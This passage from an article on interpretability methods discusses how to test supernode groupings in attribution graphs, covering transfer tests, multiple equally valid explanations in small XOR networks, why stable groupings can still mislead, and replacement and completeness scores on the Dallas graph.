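Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they also trained small models to follow two rules: copy from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table when given another. Switching off components confirmed that, in six trained models, the two rules relied on different parts. On these models, the same tests detected differences in both the circuits and what they do.

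We could try a similar transfer test on supernodes. If two paraphrases give different diagrams, we can use the supernodes from each diagram to try to change the answer on both prompts. If both sets of supernodes work on both prompts, the diagrams probably differ because of how we selected the features. If each set works only on its own prompt, the model may handle the prompts differently, or feature splitting may have caused different near-duplicate features to be active on each prompt.

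The details of such a test can change its result. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, rather than only the edges in the circuit, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had already reported similar sensitivity in 2024. If a test of a supernode diagram lets the features in the boxes act through any connection, it can support the choice of boxes but not the arrows.

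### Is there only one right explanation?

If two explanations disagree and both pass every test, more careful testing with the same methods won't help. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check a huge number of explanations exhaustively.

One of the networks computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

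The researchers first found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons whose responses to interventions exactly matched one of the algorithms. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network's neurons in 159 different ways, so even perfect agreement under intervention didn't identify a single algorithm.

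Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn a great many tasks, so this could be encouraging, but these networks are far too small to tell. The researchers say anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

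Whether it matters that several explanations are equally good depends on the claim. If we only want to know which features to change to switch the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", several explanations can be equally useful. But if we claim that the model reaches "Austin" through Texas, an equally good explanation without Texas is a serious problem.

The edges of an attribution graph are fixed once we have chosen a prompt, a transcoder and the rules for building the graph. Most of our freedom in forming an explanation comes from choosing the transcoder and from selecting, grouping and naming features. When two explanations compete, it is therefore useful to find a step on which they disagree and test that step in the original model.

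### Why stable groups can still be wrong

A stability check can reveal only errors that depend on the choices we change. Regrouping a graph doesn't change its edges, error nodes or frozen attention. If a cross-layer transcoder has skipped a step, that step will be missing from every grouping of its features, even if the resulting diagrams match perfectly.

Patel and colleagues' arithmetic graphs show that an uninformative kind of group can recur across graphs. The 1,228 groups named for visible tokens, such as "plus sign", had only 368 different names, so similar groups evidently appeared in many graphs.

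Misleading labels can be as stable as accurate ones. If several runs use the same texts for each feature, they will probably repeat the same misleading name. A different annotator who sees only those texts may make the same mistake.

We learn most by changing whatever could have produced the suspected error. If we suspect that a cross-layer transcoder created a shortcut, we learn more by using neurons in place of its features than by grouping those features in ten different ways. No regrouping will help if we suspect that attention decided the answer.

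### The public Dallas graph

The Dallas graph on Neuronpedia shows how some of these checks work on a real case. Birardi and Paulo compared a human grouping of this graph with their own automatic one.

| Grouping | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The automatic version has better scores than the human version, but it also has about 22 times as many features, and both scores tend to rise when we group more features. The paper's appendix gives 22 features for the human version instead of 21, which makes no difference here.

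The replacement score is the probability that a backward walk from the output reaches a token. Here, everything outside the boxes counts as unexplained, so the walk stops at ungrouped features as well as at error nodes. Putting one more feature in a box lets walks that used to stop there continue, and some of them may reach a token. Walks that already reached a token are unaffected, so the score can't fall.

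Adding a feature can't lower completeness either. Completeness equals 1 − (1 − replacement) / L, where L is the average number of jumps in the walk. An added feature never lowers the replacement score or shortens a walk, so the fraction we subtract can't grow.

The toy graph from the first section, in which the output depends on F and G and an error node feeds F, illustrates this.

| Features in boxes | Replacement | Completeness |
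|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| F and G | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Neither score can show that a grouping is sound, because both depend only on which features are in boxes. The rise can have exceptions if a program lets the contributions of ungrouped features cancel those of error nodes (see the section on error nodes). These exceptions would make the scores harder to interpret without making them better for judging groups.

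A low score can still limit the conclusions a diagram supports. In the human version, 70% of the influence on the output passes through ungrouped features or error nodes at some point, compared with 47% in the automatic version. The human version may show a real route to "Austin", but it can't show that this route accounts for most of the answer. Gemma also gives "Austin" a probability of only 30% on this prompt, so neither diagram explains a confident answer.

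The Jaccard index for the two sets of features can't exceed 21/458, or about 0.05, yet both groupings did about equally well in the swap test. As in the copying task, low overlap doesn't show that either version is wrong.

None of these numbers tests whether the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. To test that, we would first calculate how much of the input to the "Texas" features comes from the "Dallas" features and how much comes from error nodes. If the "Dallas" share is substantial, we would then suppress the "Dallas" features in Gemma and measure the "Texas" features and the later "say Austin" features. Suppressing the "Texas" features separately would help show how much of the effect on "say Austin" passes through them.

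### How reliable are the checks?

How much a pass or a failure means depends on how often each check catches a bad explanation and how often it rejects a good one. The studies of supernodes described here give only rough indications of these rates. Their tests catch crude mistakes, such as random groups and shuffled labels. But the groups in the arithmetic graphs scored well on feature detection even though almost none of them identified a mechanism.

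A better study would start with models whose mechanisms researchers already know, such as those that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow two rules. The researchers would write a correct explanation and introduce mistakes into copies of it, for example by moving one feature, merging two steps or swapping two names. They would then run each check on every version to see which mistakes it catches and how often it wrongly flags the correct explanation.

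Running more checks raises the risk of a false alarm. If a good explanation had a 10% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it would have about a 65% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Rejecting explanations after a single failure would then discard most of the good ones. It is better to use a failure to choose the next test, as in the table at the start.

Treating any particular score as a pass mark would also be a mistake. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, but this applies to circuits built from many prompts. For a supernode diagram, it is more useful to report the level of agreement, the features that moved and the claims that changed.
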